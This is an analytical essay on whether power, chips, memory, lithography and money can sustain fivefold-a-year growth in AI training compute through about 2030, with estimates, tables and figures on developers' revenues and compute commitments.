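The United States has around 1,300 GW of generating capacity, so 9 GW is less than 1% of it, but a run can use only the power that reaches its own sites, and its developer has to share the national supply with everyone else. Epoch AI accounted for this sharing in a 2024 study. It projected that American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW of the total going to ordinary computing. The largest AI company would get a third of the remaining 30 GW and could put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one run. That estimate now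 looks low, because AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, and EPRI expects those in the United States to exceed 50 GW by 2030. Applying the same shares to 50 GW would give one run about 13 GW.

An estimate can also go wrong by counting announced capacity as working capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW in operation out of more than 9 GW planned for 2029. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts over 350 announced campuses of more than 100 MW, the largest of which would also need to build their own off-grid power supply. An estimate for a run starting within a year should count only working capacity, while one for a run in 2028 can reasonably include sites under construction, with some allowance for delay.

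### What delays new supply

In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is double the 485 TWh of 2025 and equals an average power of 114 GW. A 9 GW run lasting 180 days would use about 40 TWh, or 4% of the year's total, so the world will have enough energy for it. The difficulty is getting that energy to the right places. The Outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 GW in total (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). They average just over half a gigawatt each, so the run would need about 17 sites of that size.

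The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists four bottlenecks in power (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines) and two in chipmaking (memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together). The IEA says these bottlenecks are why its forecast for 2030 has hardly moved since 2025, even though technology companies have raised their spending sharply.

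Connecting to the grid is slow partly because the operator must first study how a new plant or data centre would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. The median wait for American power plants has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

Even after approval, power can arrive late. *US Grid Constraints*, a 2026 analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers. Waiting times for large transformers and gas turbines have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. A new gas plant now takes at least four years instead of two.

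In PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of power projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements, mostly because of refused permits, late equipment or failed financing.

Local opponents of data centres have some real grievances. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near the gas turbines of xAI's first Colossus site. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76%, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres.

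All this leaves the American grid with little spare capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate it by subtracting peak demand and the required reserve from the supply that operators can rely on at peak times. They expect it to fall below zero in 2027. The grid gains barely 15 GW of reliable capacity a year for all its customers, while developers are adding 21 GW of data centres in 2026. Solar farms and batteries will each add over 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but they contribute much less when the grid is short of power.

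### On-site generation and flexible demand

Many developers are now building their own generators, usually gas-fired, instead of waiting for a grid connection. Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW data centre that xAI brought online this way in 122 days. A site without a grid connection normally needs costly spare generators, but AI companies accept more interruptions than earlier customers did. Meta targets only 99% uptime for many of its AI data centres and gives them no backup generators.

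Forecasts of on-site gas power at data centres differ widely. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the United States alone could pass 40 GW by 2028. They note that the turbine shortage was easier to get round than many had feared, because makers of fuel cells and reciprocating engines supplied alternatives. Their forecast tracks individual buildings and generators, which is a point in its favour, but it requires very fast construction over the next two years.

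Flexible demand uses the spare capacity that grids have for most of the year, when demand is below its peak. Ostrovsky reports that American data centres could free 76 GW by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% at the right times, the equivalent of about 22 hours of complete shutdown. A Duke University study described by CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) estimated that roughly 100 GW of capacity could connect without new power plants or lines. A developer could probably tolerate a one-day pause in a six-month training run, but the industry has only begun to work on the technical problem of pausing hundreds of megawatts of equipment on command.

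### A hard limit or a matter of price

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that power would probably limit training runs first, ahead of chip production. Anthropic made a similar case in July 2025, writing that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country, after two decades of almost flat electricity demand, was not equipped to provide it. Companies' choice of sites also suggests that power is hard to buy. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* points out that they are choosing training sites by how soon they can get power, which has taken multi-gigawatt projects to states such as Louisiana that had hosted almost no data centres.

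The opposing view is that AI companies can outbid almost anyone for electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. Spread over five years, the hardware costs $6 billion a year. Electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $1 billion a year, so even doubling its price would add only modestly to the total. In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. It had conceded in its 2024 study that a developer willing to pay could arrange much more supply within three to five years.

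The two sides mostly disagree about timing, because even a rich buyer has to wait for a turbine. For 2.4e29 FLOP, the price view seems more accurate. The run needs 5 to 13 GW in early 2030, and a company that orders equipment in 2026 or 2027 has a fair chance of getting it in time, though delay is a bigger risk than outright failure.

Tenfold generations reach the limits of the power supply sooner. If efficiency improves 40% and compute grows fivefold each year, the second generation needs about 5 GW, the third 28 GW and the fourth 176 GW. A company with a very large share of the country's AI data centres might be able to power the third, especially with 8-bit arithmetic. The fifth needs 1,100 GW. Even if the American grid added 20 GW of reliable capacity a year and no other customer received any of it, supplying that much would take 55 years.

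## Counting the chips and memory

A data centre with enough power also needs enough chips to fill it. The number of chips a training run needs is its training compute divided by the work one chip does during the run:

chips = training compute / (speed per chip × utilisation × run time)

The world's supply of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, so the H100 is a convenient chip to start with. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into this unit by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The Blackwell chips that trained GPT-6 Astra each count as about 2.5 H100s.

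### The chips for five generations

Take the same run as in the power estimate, 180 days at 40% utilisation. At 1e15 FLOP/s per H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, five threefold generations need:

2.43e29 / (1e15 × 0.4 × 1.56e7) = 3.9e7

That is 39 million H100s, or about 16 million Blackwells. Astra took a little over 100,000 Blackwells. Five tenfold generations need 16 billion H100s, which is 800 times all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

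The speed in the formula must match the arithmetic the run uses. Training in 8-bit arithmetic halves both totals. Nvidia designed Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, mostly for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic, according to Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis. Putting Rubin's 4-bit speed into the formula for a 16-bit run would make the chip count several times too low.

Reinforcement learning raises the number of chips needed. The model spends much of that stage writing answers, which leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for this stage. If half of the run's compute went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the average would fall to 16% and the run would need 98 million H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve that to 49 million,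 so 39 million seems a fair central figure.

### Packaging, memory, wafers and lithography

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI processors. It prints them on silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processors and memory in a step called advanced packaging, mostly with a process called CoWoS. The stage with the least capacity limits how fast output can grow.

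Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC increased the capacity of its CoWoS packaging lines from roughly 14,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later, by Epoch AI's figures. The market researcher TrendForce projects 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* forecasts that the shortfall will narrow from about 20% of demand to 10% over the year.

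Memory is the stage that limits AI chip production in 2026. The three HBM makers have sold nearly all they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips worsen the shortage because they carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but a wafer of HBM takes as much factory capacity as three wafers of standard server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

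The lasting remedy for the memory shortage is to build new factories, which takes two to three years. Memory makers stopped starting new ones in 2023, when they were losing money. Micron expects the first wafers from its Idaho plant in mid-2027 and meaningful shipments from its Tongluo site in Taiwan in the 2028 financial year, according to Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* Some customers are so short of memory that they have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

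Wafers for the processors have been easier to get, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. AI companies are quickly taking up the rest. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines (the name refers to a manufacturing generation, not a measured size). He expects companies to add 50 GW of AI computing in 2027. If it were all Rubin, it would take 2.75 million wafers, equal to around 80% of the world's supply of 3-to-5-nanometre wafers for chips shipped in 2025.

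The wafers and the memory both depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. Patel calculates that a gigawatt occupies about three and a half of these machines for a year. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt need 1.1 million passes, and the memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year.

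Making the 9 GW of chips that 2.4e29 FLOP is likely to need would occupy about 32 of ASML's machines for a year. Patel counted 250 to 300 in the world in early 2026. He expected ASML to build about 70 that year, 80 the next and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all 700 worked on AI, they could make 200 GW of chips a year. They would need five and a half years to make the 1,100 GW for 1e32 FLOP.

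Patel's forecast for ASML may be a little low. JPMorgan analysts reported that the company was looking at ways to build more than 110 EUV machines in 2028 (Insider Monkey, *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*). In October, ASML's chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

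AI companies could easily pay for more of ASML's machines. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, and the machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. But Patel argues that it would take years to turn more money into more machines. Each one needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, where perhaps a thousand specialists do this work, and ASML has more than ten thousand suppliers. Many of these suppliers expect less growth in AI demand than the AI companies do, and they remember earlier busts. Patel accepts that a determined buyer could speed this up by paying Zeiss and every other supplier to expand.

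Manufacturers could also make AI chips on older lines that don't need EUV. Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, has about a third of the 16-bit speed of a recent one. Patel replied that raw speed understates the difference, because chips work in large groups and lose time whenever data passes between them. At one serving task, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper. That is weak evidence against older lines, because both chips come from the same manufacturing generation and the test measured serving models, not training them. Older lines would probably help somewhat, but they would use a lot of power.

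### How fast the world's stock is growing

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, faster than the supply of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Longer training runs account for most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which, combined with the growth in chips, would increase training compute 4.6-fold a year. The remainder is small enough to have come from better utilisation, or from the largest runs using a slightly larger share of the world's chips.

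That arrangement is ending. The stock of computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, perhaps in 2027. After that, if the stock still grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest run's share of the world's chips must almost double every year for training compute to grow fivefold.

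The amount of computing power that new chips add each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 2.5-fold rate fits manufacturers' plans. TSMC forecasts that its revenue from AI chips will grow by 55 to 60% a year, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. Chips have also become about 1.6 times as fast each year, and multiplying the two growth rates gives about 2.5. If part of TSMC's revenue growth comes from higher prices, computing power will grow more slowly than this.

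The table extends the 2.5-fold trend from the last quarter of 2025, when all the designers together shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. I calculated that total from Nvidia's shipments of 2.96 million, which were 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *Ranked*. The power column starts with Patel's figure of 30 GW for 2026 and assumes efficiency improves 40% a year. The last two columns use his figures for EUV machines.

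| Year | Computing power added (H100-equivalents) | World stock at year's end | Power of the new chips | EUV machines they need | EUV machines in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 30 GW | 105 | 345 |
| 2027 | 83 million | 136 million | 54 GW | 190 | 425 |
| 2028 | 207 million | 343 million | 96 GW | 340 | 515 |
| 2029 | 517 million | 860 million | 171 GW | 600 | 610 |

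By 2029 AI would need nearly every EUV machine in the world, leaving almost none for phones, laptops or ordinary servers. This estimate is rough, since newer machines are faster and later chips may need more or fewer wafers per gigawatt. Still, it supports Patel's view that lithography will become the bottleneck in 2028 or 2029. Once AI has taken all the machines it can from other products, new computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, because the number of machines grows by only about 20% a year and chips improve by 40%.

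In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel expects slower growth than the table shows, with about 70 GW of new chips in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. At the same efficiencies, the stock would reach about 570 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. This seems more realistic than the table's path.

### How much of the stock one run can use

A run that ends in early 2030 has to begin in mid-2029. The world would then have about 540 million H100-equivalents if the trend continues, or 400 million on Patel's forecast. The 39 million needed for five threefold generations would be 7 to 10% of that stock. Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents were slightly under 1% of the world's stock in mid-2026.

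No developer has the whole stock to draw on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
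| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Shares based on these figures should be calculated from the chips in operation, not the chips sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. If 16 million were running, OpenAI had 11% of them and the five developers together had 38%.

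The leaders' shares are rising. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking about 30% of the computing power added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% of what is added in 2027. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's stock and grow a third faster than it does would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they would have little share left to gain and could grow only as fast as chip production.

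Even inside these companies, only a small part of the computing power goes to the final training run. Patel puts the typical split at 50% for research, 10% for developing the model and 40% for inference (running models for users). He says that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 MW for about two months, while the company had gigawatts. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing fourfold a year, the company had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and training Astra used 7% of them.

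If one developer has a quarter of the world's stock in mid-2029, or 100 to 135 million H100-equivalents, the fifth threefold generation would take 29 to 39% of its chips for six months. That would be a large increase from 7% and would mean cutting research or service to customers, but a company that badly wanted the model could do it. If the developer instead had 11% of the stock, OpenAI's share in 2025, the same run would take at least two thirds of its chips, which looks much less likely. So the chip limit on this run depends about as much on how concentrated the industry becomes as on how many chips it makes.

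A developer that raised the final run's share of its compute from 7% to 35% would increase training compute fivefold with no new chips. That is nearly one and a half generations, counting each generation as a threefold increase. A developer can do this only once, and it would have to connect far more chips than anyone has yet used in a single run.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 was more optimistic. It expected that one developer could put 100 million H100-equivalents into a single run and reach 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 1e29 to 5e30. It assumed that production of AI chips would grow 30 to 100% a year, that one developer would hold 10 to 40% of the stock, and that about 80% of that developer's chips would be free for training. Supply has kept up with the forecast so far. A developer that held a quarter of a stock of 540 million H100-equivalents, and could use 80% of its share for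 training, would have 108 million for a run. The 80% is the weak assumption, because it came from a simple argument about how companies should divide their computing power and is far above the share they actually use for training. The study is better read as an estimate of what a developer could do if it put nearly all its computing power into one model.

If each generation uses ten times the training compute of the last, the world runs out of chips much sooner. Suppose chip additions after 2029 rise by 20 GW each year and efficiency keeps improving 40% a year. At fivefold growth in training compute, the third generation, at 1e30 FLOP, would need about a fifth of the world's chips, which is most of what even a dominant company would have. The fourth would need nearly all of them, and the fifth about four times as many as would exist. Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC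 used all its most advanced lines for AI chips until 2030. The largest possible run was still 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

### How much further chips can improve

All these projections rely on better chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* attributes the improvement to better designs, more transistors in the same area, and arithmetic with fewer bits.

Developers have little left to gain from using fewer bits per number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A developer still training in 16 bits could gain a factor of four by moving to 4 bits, if the model learned equally well. That is little more than the threefold increase of one generation.

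Transistors have more room to improve, but perhaps not much. *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay by Constantin, describes two limits that the industry might reach around 2030. When the switching part of a silicon transistor is only 4 or 5 nanometres long, heat can randomly switch it on and off. Lithography also can't print details much smaller than the wavelength of its light, and the chair of the industry's planning group expected that method to reach its limit around 2029. Manufacturers could then turn to materials other than silicon or stack transistors in layers, which Constantin thought might raise density tenfold by 2030. Stacking makes heat harder to remove, which is a particular problem for memory because it loses data faster when warm.

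Predictions of this kind have a mixed record. Constantin also calculated that slow memory might keep training compute from growing more than threefold between 2023 and 2030. Astra passed that bound with about 50 times GPT-4's compute. Constantin had noted that the bound would not hold if people found enough ways to reduce memory accesses through software.

AI servers use far more energy per operation than the thermodynamic minimum. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3e-21 joules at room temperature. Current AI servers use about 6e-13 joules per operation, 200 million times as much. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, they would still use 200,000 times the minimum. The practical limits come much earlier, because real transistors need far more energy than the minimum to switch reliably, and moving data between chips and memory also takes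 energy.

Five threefold generations require efficiency to keep improving at its present rate only until about 2029, when the next few chip designs will be in production or close to it. Five tenfold generations require that rate to last until late 2033, well past the date when shrinking transistors may stop helping. If efficiency stopped improving in early 2030, a 1e32 FLOP run would need about 3,800 GW, roughly the world's average electricity demand.

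## Estimating the cost and the building time

A developer that can find 9 GW of power and 39 million H100-equivalents for the fifth threefold generation must still pay for them, and must order them years before the new model earns anything. "The cost of a model" can mean what one training run uses up, what it costs to build the system the run uses, or what the developer spends on computing in a year. For GPT-6 Astra these are roughly $0.4 billion, $8 billion and $40 billion, so confusing them can put an estimate off by a factor of up to 100.

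### Run, system and yearly spending

The cost of one run is the number of chip-hours it takes, multiplied by the price of each. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = training compute / (speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 40% utilisation, Astra's 1e27 FLOP would take about 690 million H100-hours. Denain and Wu assume that chips of that class rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the compute would cost $1.0 billion to $2.1 billion.

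An owner can instead charge the run for the share of the system's life that it uses. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200 MW campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. That is $41 billion per gigawatt, close to the $38 billion in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the computing equipment lasts five years, the rest lasts twenty and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $7 billion a year to own and run.

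On this basis, Astra's 190 MW system cost about $8 billion, and using it for 116 days cost its owner about $0.4 billion. An estimate based on H100 rents is higher because rents include the provider's interest costs and profit, and because an H100 does less work per dollar than the Blackwells OpenAI used. The $0.4 billion figure is consistent with a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, that puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

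Yearly compute spending is much larger than the cost of a single training run because it also covers experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Epoch AI put OpenAI's yearly spending at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. It has since grown about threefold a year, which implies about $40 billion by mid-2026.

For the fifth threefold generation, a 9 GW system at $41 billion per gigawatt would cost about $370 billion. An estimate based on the number of chips gives a similar figure. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus holds about 1,170 racks and costs $7 million per rack with everything included. The run needs about 16 million Blackwells, or 217,000 racks, which would cost $1.5 trillion today. If performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year for 3.4 years, the cost falls to $390 billion.

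The run itself would cost about $32 billion in electricity and depreciation of that system. At market rents, it would cost $65 billion to $130 billion, assuming the same improvement in chips. If the cost of a run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as it has recently, it would rise from Astra's $0.4 billion to $30 billion. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured in an earlier study going back to 2016, it would reach only $8 billion, which would not be enough to keep training compute growing fivefold.

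The developer's total spending depends on what share of its computing power the run uses. If the run uses a third, as it might at a dominant company, the developer needs 27 GW in all. Owning and running that much would cost about $190 billion a year, and renting it could cost $400 billion. If the run used only 7%, as Astra's did, the total would exceed $900 billion a year even if the developer owned all the capacity.

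### Five tenfold generations against world output

The table uses the owner's cost for every figure except the upper one for the developer's spending after five threefold generations, which uses rents. Both future cases assume that the final run takes a third of the developer's computing power.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Five threefold generations | Five tenfold generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.19 GW | 9 GW | 1,100 GW |
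| One run | $0.4 billion | $32 billion | $3.9 trillion |
| The system | $8 billion | $370 billion | $45 trillion |
| Developer's compute spending per year | About $40 billion | $190 to 400 billion | $23 trillion |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The system for 1e32 FLOP would cost more than a third of that, and its owner's yearly spending on computing would be about a fifth of world output. These figures already assume efficiency gains of 40% a year for seven years.

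Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American data centres now in the pipeline will take $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. That would be 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than went into the country's canal, railway or electrification booms. A single system for the fifth tenfold generation would cost over four times that $10.3 trillion.

The earlier tenfold steps are less expensive. The second needs a system costing about $200 billion, the third $1.1 trillion and the fourth $7 trillion. Money therefore runs out around the third step, at about the same point as power and chips.

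### What the developers earn and owe

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two companies are combined so that customers moving from one to the other do not distort the trend.

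Revenue growth slowed in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. OpenAI has the worse problem. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*).

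The *Journal*'s sources partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which had a far lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's models from a year earlier. Better prediction evidently doesn't guarantee that customers will spend more. Two months is a short period, though, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters.

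Anthropic is also losing less money than OpenAI. By Parekh's reading of its securities filing, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That rose to nearly 60 cents in the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, Landymore writes. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It still has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

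Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of it to a non-cash loss from a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share offering in November raised another $81 billion.

Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest by 2045. The first year's bill is slightly more than the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the third quarter. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average $117 billion a year. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's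 S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in contracts in the first version of the S-1 filing, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount.

OpenAI has less revenue, and more of what it owes is due sooner. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times the company's current annual revenue.

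### The companies that build the data centres

Most of the money for construction comes from larger firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. The $370 billion system would cost half of this year's expected total, or about 20 months of Amazon's spending. One of these companies could probably pay for it over two or three years of construction, especially since the system would continue serving customers after the training run.

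The technology companies can no longer easily pay for this from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion the year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how the industry is raising the rest through leases, joint ventures and private loans. These bring in new lenders, but the loans depend on rent from a few AI companies, and much of the borrowing stays off the technology companies' balance sheets. If one of those AI companies stopped growing, it could therefore become harder for all the others to borrow.

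An estimate of the money available that included both this capital spending and the developers' commitments would count much of the same money twice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion. Google will use rent of this kind to pay for data centres already included in its capital spending.

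### How fast revenue has to grow

Scaling can continue if revenue grows fast enough to pay for each step before the developer has to order the next. The revenue required is the yearly compute bill divided by the share of revenue that can go to compute. If that share is 60%, as it recently was at Anthropic, a bill of $190 to 400 billion requires revenue of about $320 to 670 billion a year.

Anthropic would have to grow from $68 billion to that range in about three years, which means growing 1.7- to 2.1-fold a year. OpenAI, starting from $50 billion, would have to grow 1.9- to 2.4-fold a year. Doubling each year, or growing 19% a quarter, is much slower than either company's growth up to the summer of 2026. But You and Bye note that technology companies very rarely double their revenue in a year once it exceeds even $1 billion, and they expect growth to slow as the developers approach the size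 of the world's largest firms.

Selling new shares and borrowing can cover a shortfall in revenue for a year or two, as they have for OpenAI, but not for much longer, because each threefold generation needs a system that costs about 2.4 times as much as the one before.

### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow well before investors ran out of money. Nobody knows what a much larger model will earn, and a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much. So investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Bigger projects also take longer to get from planning to the model's release.

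| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do or wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to 30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

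Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Adding a year for each tenfold increase would give a delay of less than two years. The five-year figure assumes that delays accumulate from one step to the next, which makes it the less certain part of the argument.

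The pace of scaling depends heavily on whether investors will fund a larger system before they see sales from the last one. If they wait, and each system takes two years to build, followed by a six-month training run and six months of sales, each generation takes three years. Tripling training compute with each generation would then increase it only 1.44-fold a year, and five generations would take fifteen years. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year, it triples every eight months, so a developer with a two-year building time has to order about three generations ahead of its latest results.

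A developer would have to order the $370 billion system by about mid-2027 to start a run in mid-2029. Even if Anthropic's revenue doubled over the coming year, the system would cost about three times the company's annual revenue at that point.

Companies have so far been willing to order compute ahead of their results, as the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI show. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold rate it started from in 2025. This counts against the prediction that caution would soon slow investment. Spending probably kept growing this fast because revenue rose so quickly. Companies are still cautious, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows its revenue, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario,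 near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints.

The part about building time has held up better. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. When demand exceeds the capacity that has been built, developers pay more for it, so spending can grow faster than the supply of computing power.

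Epoch AI's last row is probably too pessimistic for the fifth threefold generation. The chip industry has expanded greatly since 2025, and the run would need only a small share of the world's chips, so a developer would mostly wait for the data centre and its power supply. xAI built its first Colossus site unusually fast, but Epoch AI points out that Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, will take four or five years.

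### Nesov's funding argument

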